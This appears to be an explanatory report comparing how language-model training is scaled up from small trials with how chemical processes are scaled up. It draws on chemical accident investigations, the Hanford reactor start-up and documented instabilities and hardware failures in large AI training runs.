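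The forecast was accurate, but the extrapolation was short. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter run used about 2.8 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit.

A test over a longer range, a factor of about 130 in compute, used data from Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. The forecast's average error was 0.34%, and it came within 0.3% of the final loss. Under Microsoft's scaling law, a 0.3% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.1 in compute. But the test was retrospective, and Bu and colleagues also used three early checkpoints from the large run to fit the common curve. They took the prediction of the final loss from Microsoft's published law, so some of the accuracy is due to Microsoft's fit.

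The experiments also show that developers can keep τ fixed in different ways. Bergsma and colleagues made the learning rate inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, and Bu and colleagues to the square root. In DataDecide, another public set of models, it was inversely proportional to the number of steps itself. All three kept ηλT constant along the family and showed collapse.

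Bergsma and colleagues describe collapse as a sign of efficient training, but Bu and colleagues found it with good and poor choices of learning rate and weight decay, as long as they scaled these settings consistently. A team whose settings are equally bad at every size could therefore see a perfect collapse. The curves can reveal inconsistent scaling, but the team still has to compare final losses to learn whether its settings are good.

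### Noticing a fault during the run

People running a large job can compare its loss curve with a common curve. They don't yet know the job's final loss, so they can't rescale its curve in the usual way. Bergsma and colleagues instead chose the scale that best matched the large job's curve to a small model's between 25% and 50% of training. After that, any growing gap between the two curves suggests a problem.

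In one of their runs, with 1.8 billion parameters, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. When the team compared the run with a 500-million-parameter model, they found that it had begun to drift at about 60%, just when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware. This led them to a numerical fault in the program that calculated the loss, which appeared only when the hardware split each batch into pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed the fault and restarted from before the drift, the run followed the small model's curve closely.

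The team seems to have traced the drift after noticing the late rise, so the case shows that an earlier warning was available, but not that anyone acted on it. The method could also miss a fault present in the small run, because that fault would become part of the reference curve, and matching the curves between 25% and 50% could hide a problem that began before then.

The same comparison can save compute in tuning. Bergsma and colleagues matched each run's partial curve to a predicted one and extended it. This let them pick a nearly ideal weight decay after 10% of training for a model with 3.3 billion parameters, and after 30% for one with 1.7 billion. Choosing the run that was ahead at that point failed on the smaller model.

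### Comparison with chemical similarity

Qiu and colleagues compare collapse to similar patterns in physics, such as the single curve that magnets of different sizes follow near a critical temperature. The comparison with chemical engineering is this report's inference and appears in none of these papers. The closest match is between τ and the Damköhler number, since both are ratios of two times. A common loss curve also resembles the single curve of power number against Reynolds number that applies to stirred tanks of every size.

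The rules for training have much more mixed foundations than the engineer's ratios, however.

| What changes or stays fixed | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Width | μP | derived for very wide networks |
| Depth | divide each layer's contribution by a power of depth | derived for very deep networks, with conflicting tests at the power ½ |
| Batch size | learning rate and weight decay grow with its square root | derived for very small steps |
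| Training length, same batch size | learning rate and weight decay fall with its square root | observed at Apple; Bu and colleagues derive it for a simpler class of problems |
| Tokens per parameter | keep fixed | observed; follows approximately from the Chinchilla formula, which is itself a fit |
| τ | keep fixed for a given number of tokens per parameter | observed, with support from a simplified model of noise |

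Tokens per parameter resembles a dimensionless group but isn't derived from an analysis of units. Under the Chinchilla formula, data should grow with parameter count N as N^(α/β), so the ratio stays fixed only if the two exponents are equal. With the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model ten times as large needs about 8.9 times the data. Bu and colleagues likewise say that their common curve depends on a combination of quantities staying roughly constant across sizes, which their theory assumes but doesn't prove.

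Chemical engineers and AI developers also use similarity for different purposes. An engineer usually wants the large plant to make the same product with the same yield, while a developer wants the large model to have a lower loss and keeps the training process similar so that the improvement is predictable.

Training has conflicts like the ones Damköhler found in reactors. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large needs ten times the data, so the number of steps or the batch size has to grow. But the developer can restore τ by changing the weight decay, whereas an engineer who changes the liquid in a reactor also changes the chemistry. This is probably why partial similarity can work across such large increases in scale in training.

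### What the developer can't keep the same

A larger run needs more data, which can mean repeating some of it. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 50 trillion tokens, or 625 for each active parameter, and went through its data more than once. It made its small models repeat data to a matching extent, even though they could have trained on fresh text. This is like slowing the stirrer in a small tank to imitate the poorer mixing in a large one.

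Hardware restricts the batch size. Zhang and colleagues note that a batch has to be large enough to keep a big cluster of chips busy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that small batches are often more convenient for tuning. Teams also differ in how they increase the batch size. For example, the 2026 paper *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* raises it with the square root of the model's width.

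Larger batches help because averaging over more text reduces the noise in each step. Up to a point called the critical batch size, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. Beyond that size, the noise is already low, so adding more text to each step helps much less. Bergsma and colleagues report that the best τ stops being constant above the critical batch size. The weight decay may therefore need tuning again if the trials are below that size and the large run is above it. This is less likely to happen because the critical batch size seems to rise with the amount of training data.

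Widening a model without adding layers avoids the less certain rules for depth, but it changes the ratio of width to depth. Bu and colleagues recommend keeping that ratio fixed, though their curves still coincided when it varied from 32 to 320 in models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. In chess experiments by Qiu and colleagues, adding layers shifted the rescaled curves slightly, and they couldn't tell whether the shift would disappear in larger models.

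Context length, the number of tokens the model processes at once, is easier to keep the same. Bergsma and colleagues used 8,192 tokens at all five sizes. But at a fixed context length, the work of comparing tokens with one another grows in proportion to the model's width, while the work in the other layers grows with the square of the width. The ratio of comparison work to other work in a model 4,096 wide is therefore a sixteenth of the ratio in a model 256 wide. To match the larger model's ratio, the smaller model would need a context a sixteenth as long.

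## Chemical processes that behaved differently at full size

Accident investigators have documented cases in which a company misjudged the effects of enlarging a process or never considered them. The surprises described here have four main causes: a ratio that changes with size, a threshold that the small trial never reached, a slow buildup, and ingredients that differed from those in the trial. These cases are poor evidence of how often small trials fail to predict full-size results, because plants that start up as planned aren't investigated.

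### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive until an explosion destroyed its plant in 2007. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the two owners, a chemist, developed the process by making about 110 batches in a one-litre glass reactor. In the first step, molten sodium reacts with an organic compound and gives off heat. The small reactor never needed cooling, and the chemist sometimes had to heat it. The tests never went above 193 °C, and the chemist reported no sign of violent heating.

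The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If it had the same shape as the laboratory reactor, it had about one twenty-first as much surface per litre. Most of the heat that had escaped through the glass of the small reactor would have stayed in the large one.

The first full-size batch, in January 2004, gave off unexpected heat in the first step, so T2 added cooling to that step. In Batch 5 the reaction ran away, meaning that heat sped up the reaction and made it release heat even faster. Batch 10 also became hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches instead of repeating one to find the cause, and after Batch 11 it told its investors that the start-up had succeeded. From Batch 42, in July 2005, T2 made its batches a third larger. The CSB found no record of any analysis of how this would affect the cooling.

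On 19 December 2007, during Batch 175 at T2 Laboratories, an operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. It listed several parts that could have failed, such as a stuck valve or a pipe blocked by mineral scale, but didn't determine which one did. The cooling system had no backup, and T2 did no preventive maintenance on it.

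T2 had made more than 130 of the larger batches before the explosion, so the process could run at that size as long as the cooling worked. Tests in the one-litre reactor had not shown what would happen if the cooling failed, because that reactor had never needed cooling.

T2's laboratory tests also missed a second reaction. When the CSB had T2's recipe tested in sealed cells, the intended reaction accelerated sharply at about 177 °C. Above about 199 °C, the sodium began to react with the solvent, which released much more energy. The temperature rose at 1,300 °C a minute and the cells burst. T2's hottest laboratory test had stopped about 6 °C below this second threshold. In production, the operators started cooling at about 182 °C, 17 °C below the threshold.

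A laboratory test could therefore have revealed the danger, but only if it went above the normal temperature range. The 110 batches showed how much product the recipe yields within that range, and running more of them would not have helped. One of T2's consultants had recommended a formal study of what could go wrong. The CSB found no evidence that T2 carried it out, and thought it would probably have shown the need for higher-temperature tests. The test results would also have affected the design of the emergency vent, which opened at 400 pounds per square inch. The CSB calculated that a vent set to open at 75 would probably have relieved the pressure during the first reaction, before the second could begin.

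In 2004, the first production batch at MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, overheated and released toxic vapour, and nearly 200 families had to leave their homes. The process had worked perfectly in the laboratory. The company had gone from a 30-gallon test reactor to a 4,000-gallon one, which has about a fifth as much surface per litre if the shape is the same. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) attributes the accident to incorrect scaling up, but the procedure had also changed. Staff had added the ingredients in stages in the first two test batches, but they added everything at once in production. In 1979, engineers had published an account of accidents with the same product and advised adding the ingredients at a controlled rate.

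### Small increases that overwhelmed the cooling

A much smaller increase can be enough if a process is already close to its limit. Cooling grows in proportion to the temperature difference between the batch and the cooling water, but the heat from a reaction grows exponentially with temperature. A common rule of thumb is that a reaction's speed about doubles with every 10 °C rise. Suppose cooling water at 20 °C can just hold a batch at 100 °C. If the batch warms to 110 °C, the cooling increases by an eighth, while the reaction gives off heat about twice as fast. The temperature then keeps climbing until the ingredients run out or the equipment fails.

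Morton International made a yellow fuel dye in Paterson, New Jersey. The CSB's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* reports that Morton's researchers in England had added one of the two ingredients in four portions, letting the heat subside each time. The Paterson researchers decided to add it all at the start, to reduce workers' exposure to the chemical, and then heat the mixture in stages. Morton made six pilot batches of 80 to 425 gallons and kept each within temperature limits.

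Production began in 1990 in 1,000-gallon vessels. In 1996 Morton moved the process to 2,000-gallon vessels and made each batch about 9% larger, which reduced the cooling area per gallon by about 10%. These figures imply that the cooled wall area stayed about the same. Overheating occurred in 5 of 25 batches before the change and 3 of 6 after it. With so few batches, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, but a rise would be expected with less cooling area per gallon. Operators also wrote "cooling water of no use" on the batch sheet during one of the later batches.

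In April 1998 the operators started Batch 32 too warm, and they probably left the steam heating on too long and turned on the cooling too late. Because the larger vessel had already reduced the safety margin, this was enough to push the mixture past 195 °C, where the dye itself starts to break down and release heat and gas. The mixture exploded and injured nine workers.

Morton already had much of the information it needed. A university had found in 1987 that the dye released considerable heat when it decomposed, and in 1989 the English researchers recommended measuring how fast the reactions would go under the worst conditions. They sent their recommendations to Paterson, but Morton never made the measurements, and the people running the process didn't know that the dye could decompose. The plant's staff relied instead on the six successful pilot batches. Those batches showed that operators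 could control the reaction in a small vessel, but not how close they had come to losing control of it. To learn that, Morton would have needed to measure the heat output and compare it with the cooling capacity of the production vessel. The emergency vent was also too small, with an area of 28 square inches when, as Morton calculated after the accident, the decomposition required 116.

At Synthron, a maker of paint additives in Morganton, North Carolina, an order was only 12% larger than the company's standard batch, which served as the trial. The reaction's heat boiled the solvent, and a condenser above the reactor cooled the vapour and returned it as liquid. According to the CSB's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), a former manager had usually set batch sizes by trial and error, making each batch a little larger than the last until the condenser was close to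 flooding or some other limit was near.

In January 2006 a customer ordered 12% more of one product than a standard batch yields. The plant superintendent enlarged the recipe to avoid running two half-size batches. Nearly all the extra monomer, the raw material that links up to form the polymer, went into the first charge. That charge normally contains only part of the total, so the amount of monomer in the reactor rose by 45%. The plant was also short of one solvent and made up half the shortfall with another that boils at a higher temperature. Together, these changes raised the mixture's boiling point by almost 5 °C and its peak heat output to at least 2.3 times the usual level.

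The condenser couldn't remove heat fast enough, so the pressure rose and solvent vapour leaked from a hatch that the operators had secured with 4 of its 18 clamps. The vapour exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14. The CSB later measured the heat from both recipes in a laboratory and found that the modified recipe's output exceeded the condenser's estimated capacity. Synthron could have made the same measurements, but it would also have needed to know the condenser's capacity, which nobody had documented.

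Both companies lost control of a reaction, T2 after increasing the volume roughly 9,000-fold and Synthron after its order increased by 12%. They would have learned more by comparing the heat the reaction could produce with the heat the equipment could remove, under normal conditions and after a fault.

### Xenon in the Hanford B reactor

The most famous example of a threshold that a pilot plant failed to reveal comes from the B Reactor, a nuclear reactor that the chemical company DuPont built at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for the first atomic bombs. Its pilot plant was the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives the design power as 1,000 kilowatts for X-10 and 250,000 for the B Reactor. X-10 used air as its coolant, while the B Reactor used water. DuPont had little chance to learn from the pilot before committing itself. It began building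 the B Reactor in October 1943, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*, and X-10 began producing plutonium only in November, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*.

The B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944, shut down on its own the next day, and later restarted without any repair. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* describes how the team found the cause. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings and concluded that something radioactive was decaying. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that fission was producing radioactive iodine, which was turning into xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Enrico Fermi's calculations confirmed this. The xenon was absorbing too many of the neutrons the reactor needed to keep splitting uranium atoms. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume.

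Some standard reactor physics explains why a low-power pilot could run without trouble. A xenon atom either decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, or absorbs a neutron first. When the production and loss of xenon are in balance, the number of neutrons it absorbs per fission is

y × c/(λ + c)

where y is the share of fissions that lead to xenon, about 6 or 7%, λ is the rate at which xenon decays, and c is the rate at which each xenon atom absorbs neutrons. The rate c grows with the density of neutrons in the reactor. At low power it is much smaller than λ, so nearly all the xenon decays before it can absorb anything. At high power the loss approaches 6 or 7 neutrons for every 100 fissions. That was more than the B Reactor could spare with the fuel it had.

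DuPont solved the problem by adding fuel. The physicist Eugene Wigner's original design had 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004. Some scientists had complained of the company's "excessive caution", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The extra tubes held enough fuel to overcome the xenon, and workers removed the first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day 1944.

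The accounts disagree about why the reactor had extra tubes. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* reports that Wheeler had warned of substances like xenon and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, insisted on leaving room for more fuel as a precaution. Graves's colleague Babcock recalled a more general worry in an account published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He wrote that he and Graves told DuPont's manufacturing director that the design would probably fall short of 250 megawatts, and suggested using more fuel assemblies with more uranium in each. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* adds that Wigner had chosen 1,500 tubes because uranium was scarce in 1942, and credits Fermi with first suggesting 2,004. In another version, Fermi thought 1,500 were enough.

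If Babcock's memory is right, the spare tubes helped DuPont deal with xenon, a problem it hadn't specifically planned for. Doubting that its calculations covered everything was enough reason to include them.

Judging by the formula, the X-10 pilot would have lost a few neutrons to xenon, so careful measurement over the first day or two might have picked up a slight effect. To predict the problem at full size, the team would have had to look for this effect and then extrapolate with a formula that included xenon. A short test would have missed the effect even at high power, because the iodine takes hours to turn into xenon.

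### Slow build-up and different ingredients

Size is not to blame for every surprise at full scale. Some problems need time, and small trials are often short as well as small. Many plants send unused material back to the start of the process, and any impurity that isn't removed goes round with it. Suppose the fresh feed brings in one gram of an impurity on every pass, and the plant removes a fraction p of the returning stream. After n passes, the loop contains

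(1 − (1 − p)^n)/p grams

Suppose each pass through a recycling plant adds one gram of an impurity, and the plant removes 1% of what has already built up. The loop holds one gram after the first pass, 9.6 grams after ten and 63 grams after a hundred, and the amount eventually approaches 100 grams. A chemist who runs the reaction once and empties the flask sees only the first gram, and a larger flask wouldn't help. A small pilot plant with its own return loop would show the build-up if the engineers ran it long enough. For this reason, Gertenbach and Cooper want such loops in the pilot even when each step is standard technology.

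Heat and reaction products can also accumulate in material that is only being stored. The European Commission's bulletin describes a 2012 explosion involving a 70-cubic-metre tank of acrylic acid at a Nippon Shokubai plant in Himeji, Japan. The tank normally held much less liquid, and past experience with it had given little cause for concern. When the staff filled it for a test, they didn't start the circulation of liquid to the top, so the acid in the upper part stayed hot and still for a long time. Its molecules slowly joined into pairs, which released heat, and the warmer acid then began to form long chains, which released more heat. The explosion killed a firefighter and injured 36 other people.

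Neither everyday use of the tank at a low level nor a brief test with it full could have shown this. Thermometers near the top could have given a warning. Nippon Shokubai had fitted continuous temperature measurement after a similar incident in 1994, but only to tanks that received liquid hotter than 80 °C.

Slowly deteriorating equipment can have the same effect as a larger batch. Mineral scale was one of the possible causes of T2's cooling failure, and deposits can also reduce the capacity of a condenser like Synthron's. A process that had enough cooling in its first month may not have enough in its third year, even if the recipe stays the same.

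The fourth cause of surprise is a difference in the ingredients, like the impure sugars in Gertenbach and Cooper's fermentation example. Synthron's substitute solvent is a milder case, and was only one of several changes the company made at once. At a resin plant described in the same European bulletin, operators mistakenly loaded a 40-tonne batch that contained 75% of the main reactive ingredient instead of 50%. The reaction ran away and killed three people. A small trial with deliberately wrong mixtures might have revealed the danger, which no trial of the correct mixture would have shown at any size.

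Different ingredients are also an easy explanation, so investigators should test it before accepting it. They did not cause the T2 or Morton explosions. T2 had used the same shipments of raw materials in earlier successful batches, and tests of Morton's leftover ingredients found them within the expected range.

### Catalytic cracking

Fluidized beds are among the hardest equipment to scale up, yet fluid catalytic cracking, which uses them, was one of the great successes of chemical engineering. Catalytic cracking uses a catalyst to break the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones suitable for gasoline. In the fluidized version, which entered commercial use in 1942, the catalyst is a powder that circulates continuously between the reactor and a second vessel, where air burns carbon deposits off it. Knowlton (2026) attributes the process's early momentum to wartime demand for aviation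 fuel and calls it still the most important commercial use of fluidized beds.

The pilot plant opened in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in May 1940, according to EBSCO, and could process 100 barrels of oil a day. At first, the mechanical screw meant to move the catalyst around the plant performed poorly, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Fluid Catalytic Cracking Hits 50 Year Mark on the Run*. The engineers had a promising alternative, which was to let the catalyst powder fall down a tall vertical pipe, called a standpipe, and inject air to keep it loose. The weight of the powder in the pipe would provide the pressure to push it through the rest of the system.

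That pressure depends on the height of the column, so a short pipe in a small plant can't reproduce it. The engineers therefore built a test standpipe 120 feet tall. The powder flowing through it had a density of 26 pounds per cubic foot. A liquid of that density, 120 feet deep, would exert about 21.7 pounds per square inch at the bottom, and the engineers measured 20. The powder behaved much like a liquid, so they could predict the pressure in other tall pipes with a simple formula. They then converted the pilot plant to the new system.

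This approach worked partly because the pilot had an obvious fault, which the engineers traced to one component. They could test the replacement at a realistic height without building a refinery around it. T2 also saw a fault early, in its first full-size batch, but adjusted the recipe and carried on without finding out how hot the mixture could safely get. Cracking is also less dangerous when something goes wrong, because it absorbs heat. If a reactor loses its heat supply, it cools down and the reaction slows. Burning the deposits off the catalyst does release heat, though, and engineers have to control it.

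The company also took a considerable risk, because its board approved the commercial unit while the pilot plant was still circulating catalyst poorly and before the tall standpipe existed.

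## Training problems that appear only in large runs

A scaling law describes runs in which nothing goes wrong. A large run can leave its forecast curve because training becomes unstable, the machinery fails, the supply of fresh text runs out, or the run lasts so long that tiny errors add up. Several of these problems resemble the surprises in chemical plants, which came from a ratio that changed with size, a threshold that no trial had crossed, slow build-up, or different ingredients. (None of the AI sources draws this comparison, and it doesn't work for broken hardware.)

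### Sudden rises in loss

In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Its loss jumped on roughly 20 occasions during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it.

The training text may set off a loss spike, but the model or the optimizer must already be in a state that allows one. When the PaLM team replayed batches that had coincided with spikes, starting from other checkpoints, the loss didn't jump. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in small models that skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike by a few steps.

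Training can get into that state by taking steps that are too large for how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the loss near its minimum is a parabola with curvature h. With a learning rate of η, each step of plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks as long as ηh is below 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes research showing that training tends to increase the curvature until ηh exceeds 2. The loss then jumps, and the parameters often land in a flatter region where training can continue.

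With Adam, the limit also depends on the optimizer's running average of recent gradients (the measured slopes of the loss). This explains some spikes in the *COPUS* experiments. When the batch size increased partway through a run, the learning rate rose immediately, but Adam's average took a few steps to adjust, so the updates were briefly too large. A small trial with a constant batch size would not show these spikes.

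Many spikes do little harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps, from wide ones, which can reduce test results to the level of random guessing. The team's software skipped the update whenever it detected a spike and put the affected text into later batches. Unlike T2 Laboratories, a developer who crosses a threshold by accident can usually return to a checkpoint and lose only some compute.

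### Making a small model fail like a large one

Other failures develop inside the model before they affect the loss. In attention, the model gives each earlier token a score, called an attention logit. It turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. A token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. When scores reach the thousands, nearly all the weight can go to a single token. The weights then barely change when the parameters change slightly, so training can't easily correct them.

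Each score is the product of a "query" and a "key", which the model computes with two separate sets of parameters. If every parameter in both sets doubles, the score quadruples. Wortsman and colleagues suspect this is why the scores can grow out of control.

Researchers at Google DeepMind reproduced the problem in small models by raising the learning rate. Developers of large models already used a remedy, rescaling queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them, and it worked equally well in the small models. Without it, larger models became unstable at lower learning rates. A small model at a very high learning rate can therefore fail in the same way as a large model at an ordinary one. The chemical equivalent is to heat a laboratory sample well above its normal temperature, which T2 never did.

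Wortsman and colleagues also forecast a failure. They recorded the largest attention logit early in training, at step 2,000, for models of several sizes. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged, meaning that the loss rose and did not recover. They fitted a curve to the smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. In their 2026 tests, however, Zhao and colleagues found no reliable way to forecast failures from the start of a loss curve. Wortsman's group probably did better because it knew which internal quantity to measure.

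The same approach reproduced a second instability, in the output logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Near the end of training, these scores drifted to very negative values, even in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. PaLM's developers had dealt with this drift by adding z-loss, a small penalty that discourages it.

Wortsman and colleagues then looked for unreported problems and found one that closely resembles the loss of cooling surface in a large tank. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size plus a tiny constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. Gradients get smaller as models grow, but ε stays the same. Once a typical gradient is as small as ε, the update is only half as large as intended. At high learning rates, gradients in the largest models were close to the default ε of 10^−8. Lowering ε to 10^−15 improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter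 model. A developer can detect this problem from small runs by plotting gradient size against model size, even though the small models train normally.

Researchers still use stress tests with high learning rates. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes one that trains a small model at up to 16 times its tuned learning rate, following a similar test by the developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models. One limit of the method is that Wortsman and colleagues' results cover slow divergence but not sudden spikes. They also found that μP kept the best learning rate stable as models grew, but that the attention remedy was still needed at high rates, so a rule for transferring settings does not by itself prevent instability.

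### Warnings from mid-sized trials

The Chinese company Moonshot AI found a training problem in a smaller trial before it trained Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It wanted to use Muon, a newer optimizer with which models learn more from each token than they do with AdamW. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trial of Muon on a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. The model's largest attention logits soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

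The usual remedy didn't suit K2's form of attention, so Moonshot developed another, called QK-Clip. After each step, the software checks the largest logit in every attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention. If a logit exceeds 100, the software shrinks that head's query and key parameters. In the simplest case, it would halve both sets for a logit of 400, which brings the logit back to 100. With QK-Clip, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The logits reached the cap early and fell below it on their own after about 30% of the run.

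Nobody trained K2 without QK-Clip, so it isn't certain that the full run would have failed without it. But the trial was large enough to show the logits growing, and Moonshot was measuring them. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that another developer saw the same growth under Muon and used the same remedy, so the problem was not limited to Moonshot's recipe.

A year later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek still had trouble with spikes while training two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), returning to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. The lab linked them to outliers, or unusually large numbers, in the layers that contain the experts, which are blocks of parameters. The router, the part of the model that chooses which experts handle each token, seemed to make the outliers worse.

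DeepSeek limited how large some of these numbers could get. It also computed the router's outputs with slightly older parameters than the rest of the model used, to break the feedback between the two. The second measure slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only for a while after a spike. DeepSeek writes that it does not fully understand why either measure works, which makes it hard to design a small trial that would show the problem.

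Rounding can also make the router unstable. Much of the arithmetic in large runs uses BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. *InfiX-V1* (2026) attributes most of one model's spikes to low precision and outliers. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the router picks. It can also distort the count of tokens each expert has received, which the software uses to spread the work evenly. In BF16, 256 + 1 is still 256. The batches in this run grew to about 100 million tokens, which made the counts large. A trial with small batches would have smaller counts and rounding errors.

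The InfiX team began limiting outliers partway through the run, after spikes appeared. The loss rose briefly, then fell below the loss of a run without the limit. A developer who makes such a change gets a better model but can no longer use the final loss as a clean test of the original forecast.

### Failures that need many chips

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The GPUs' work is synchronized, so one failure can force the whole job to restart.

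These figures amount to one unexpected interruption per 2,100 days of work by a single GPU. At that rate, a trial on eight GPUs for a week would have less than a 3% chance of meeting one. A job on 480 GPUs would meet one every four or five days, and a team that trained a 65-billion-parameter model on that many did have hardware trouble almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). (That model is unrelated to Kimi K2.)

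But developers can't assume that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's average time between failures as 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often. The age of the hardware may be one reason for such differences. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of a 2025 video, OpenAI's staff said that failures were frequent early in GPT-4.5's training, when the hardware was new, and became much rarer later.

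Most hardware failures delay a run and raise its cost without affecting the final loss, because the job resumes from a checkpoint. Llama 3's training was productive for more than 90% of the period. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95 to 97% productive time for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The equivalent interruption rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, if Meta's servers held eight GPUs each.

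Silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting a fault, are more dangerous to a forecast. In the 32,000-GPU job, numerical trouble of this general kind caused 37 interruptions. The team traced them to seven machines, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteDance's counts over three months of 38,236 failures that gave an explicit error signal and 5,948, about 13% of the total, that did not. It ties the counts to a job on 9,600 GPUs that was productive 97% of the time, but nearly 500 failures a day are hard to reconcile with that, so the counts may include other jobs. ByteDance's software detected the silent failures through sudden rises in the loss or the gradients, by which time they could already have affected the model.

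Hardware failures are more common in large jobs because each chip has a small chance of failing and a large job uses many chips. None of the four chemical causes fits this problem well. Such a failure would rarely happen by chance in a small trial, but a team could use one to test its recovery software by disconnecting a machine on purpose.

A small run may contain the same software fault as a large one but produce too few symptoms for anyone to pursue. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the video, records that OpenAI prepared for GPT-4.5 with what its staff called "very large de-risking runs". The full run needed more computing power than any single cluster could supply, so OpenAI spread it over several. It also crashed about once every hundred or every thousand steps.

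When the staff voted on possible causes, the right one got the fewest votes. The cause was a fault in a simple summation in PyTorch, the widely used software library that OpenAI's code relied on. Most programs never run the faulty code, but OpenAI's did. Correcting it fixed several problems that had looked unrelated. At the rate the staff described, a trial of 5,000 steps would crash between 5 and 50 times if it used the same code in the same way. Finding the fault may therefore have depended less on the size of the run than on persistence in investigating the crashes, which a member of the team called "something very easy to dismiss".

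Investigating every oddity would also take a lot of work. OpenAI's staff said that about half of the things that looked bad during the run turned out to be fine. Comparing the loss with a rescaled curve from a small run, as the Cerebras team did, might help separate real faults from harmless noise.

### When fresh text runs out

OpenAI's staff also said that, starting with GPT-4.5, a lack of data limited some of their work more than a lack of compute did. A developer without enough good text can repeat some of it, but the Chinchilla formula counts repeated tokens as if they were new.

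In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error. They trained models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures that repeated the best text, fitted an ordinary scaling curve, and extended it to larger models. The larger models did worse than the curve predicted. Differences in repetition between model sizes don't explain this, because in one mixture the best 5% of the text appeared about 16 times at every size.

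Their own formula treats repetition as having diminishing returns. In its simplest form, the share of a text's information that a model has absorbed after T passes is

1 − e^(−λT)

where λ depends on the size of the model. If λ is 0.5, the first pass gives 39% of the information, the second another 24%, and the tenth less than half a percent. The full formula also accounts for the quality of the text and the length of training. It predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. Liu and colleagues measured loss on five sets of test questions instead of ordinary text, so these errors aren't directly comparable with those of other scaling laws.

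If the value of repeated text depends on model size, small trials may not forecast a large run accurately even if they repeat text the same number of times. Microsoft matched the repetitions for MAI-Base-2, and its scaling law still predicted the final loss closely, possibly because that run repeated less of its data.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same billion tokens. With a well-chosen batch size, a model with 153 million parameters kept improving for 112 passes, but one with 1.5 billion parameters improved for only 20. After that point, a model overfits, getting better at the training text and worse at new text. A developer who copied the small model's 112 passes would therefore overfit the larger one. The cause may be another ratio that changed with scale, rather than size itself, since the small model had about 6.5 unique tokens per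 parameter and the large one had 0.7. Training models of several sizes with the same number of unique tokens per parameter would help separate the two explanations.

Repetition also changes which settings work best. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a batch of 64 passages gave a loss of 2.977, and a batch of 512 gave 3.124. The noise in small batches probably makes it harder for the model to memorize the text. Under other researchers' rules, derived from single-pass training, the batch would have been three to five times larger than Min's best one. Settings tuned on fresh text may be wrong for the material the full-size run will use, as with the fermentation organisms that researchers selected on pure sugar.

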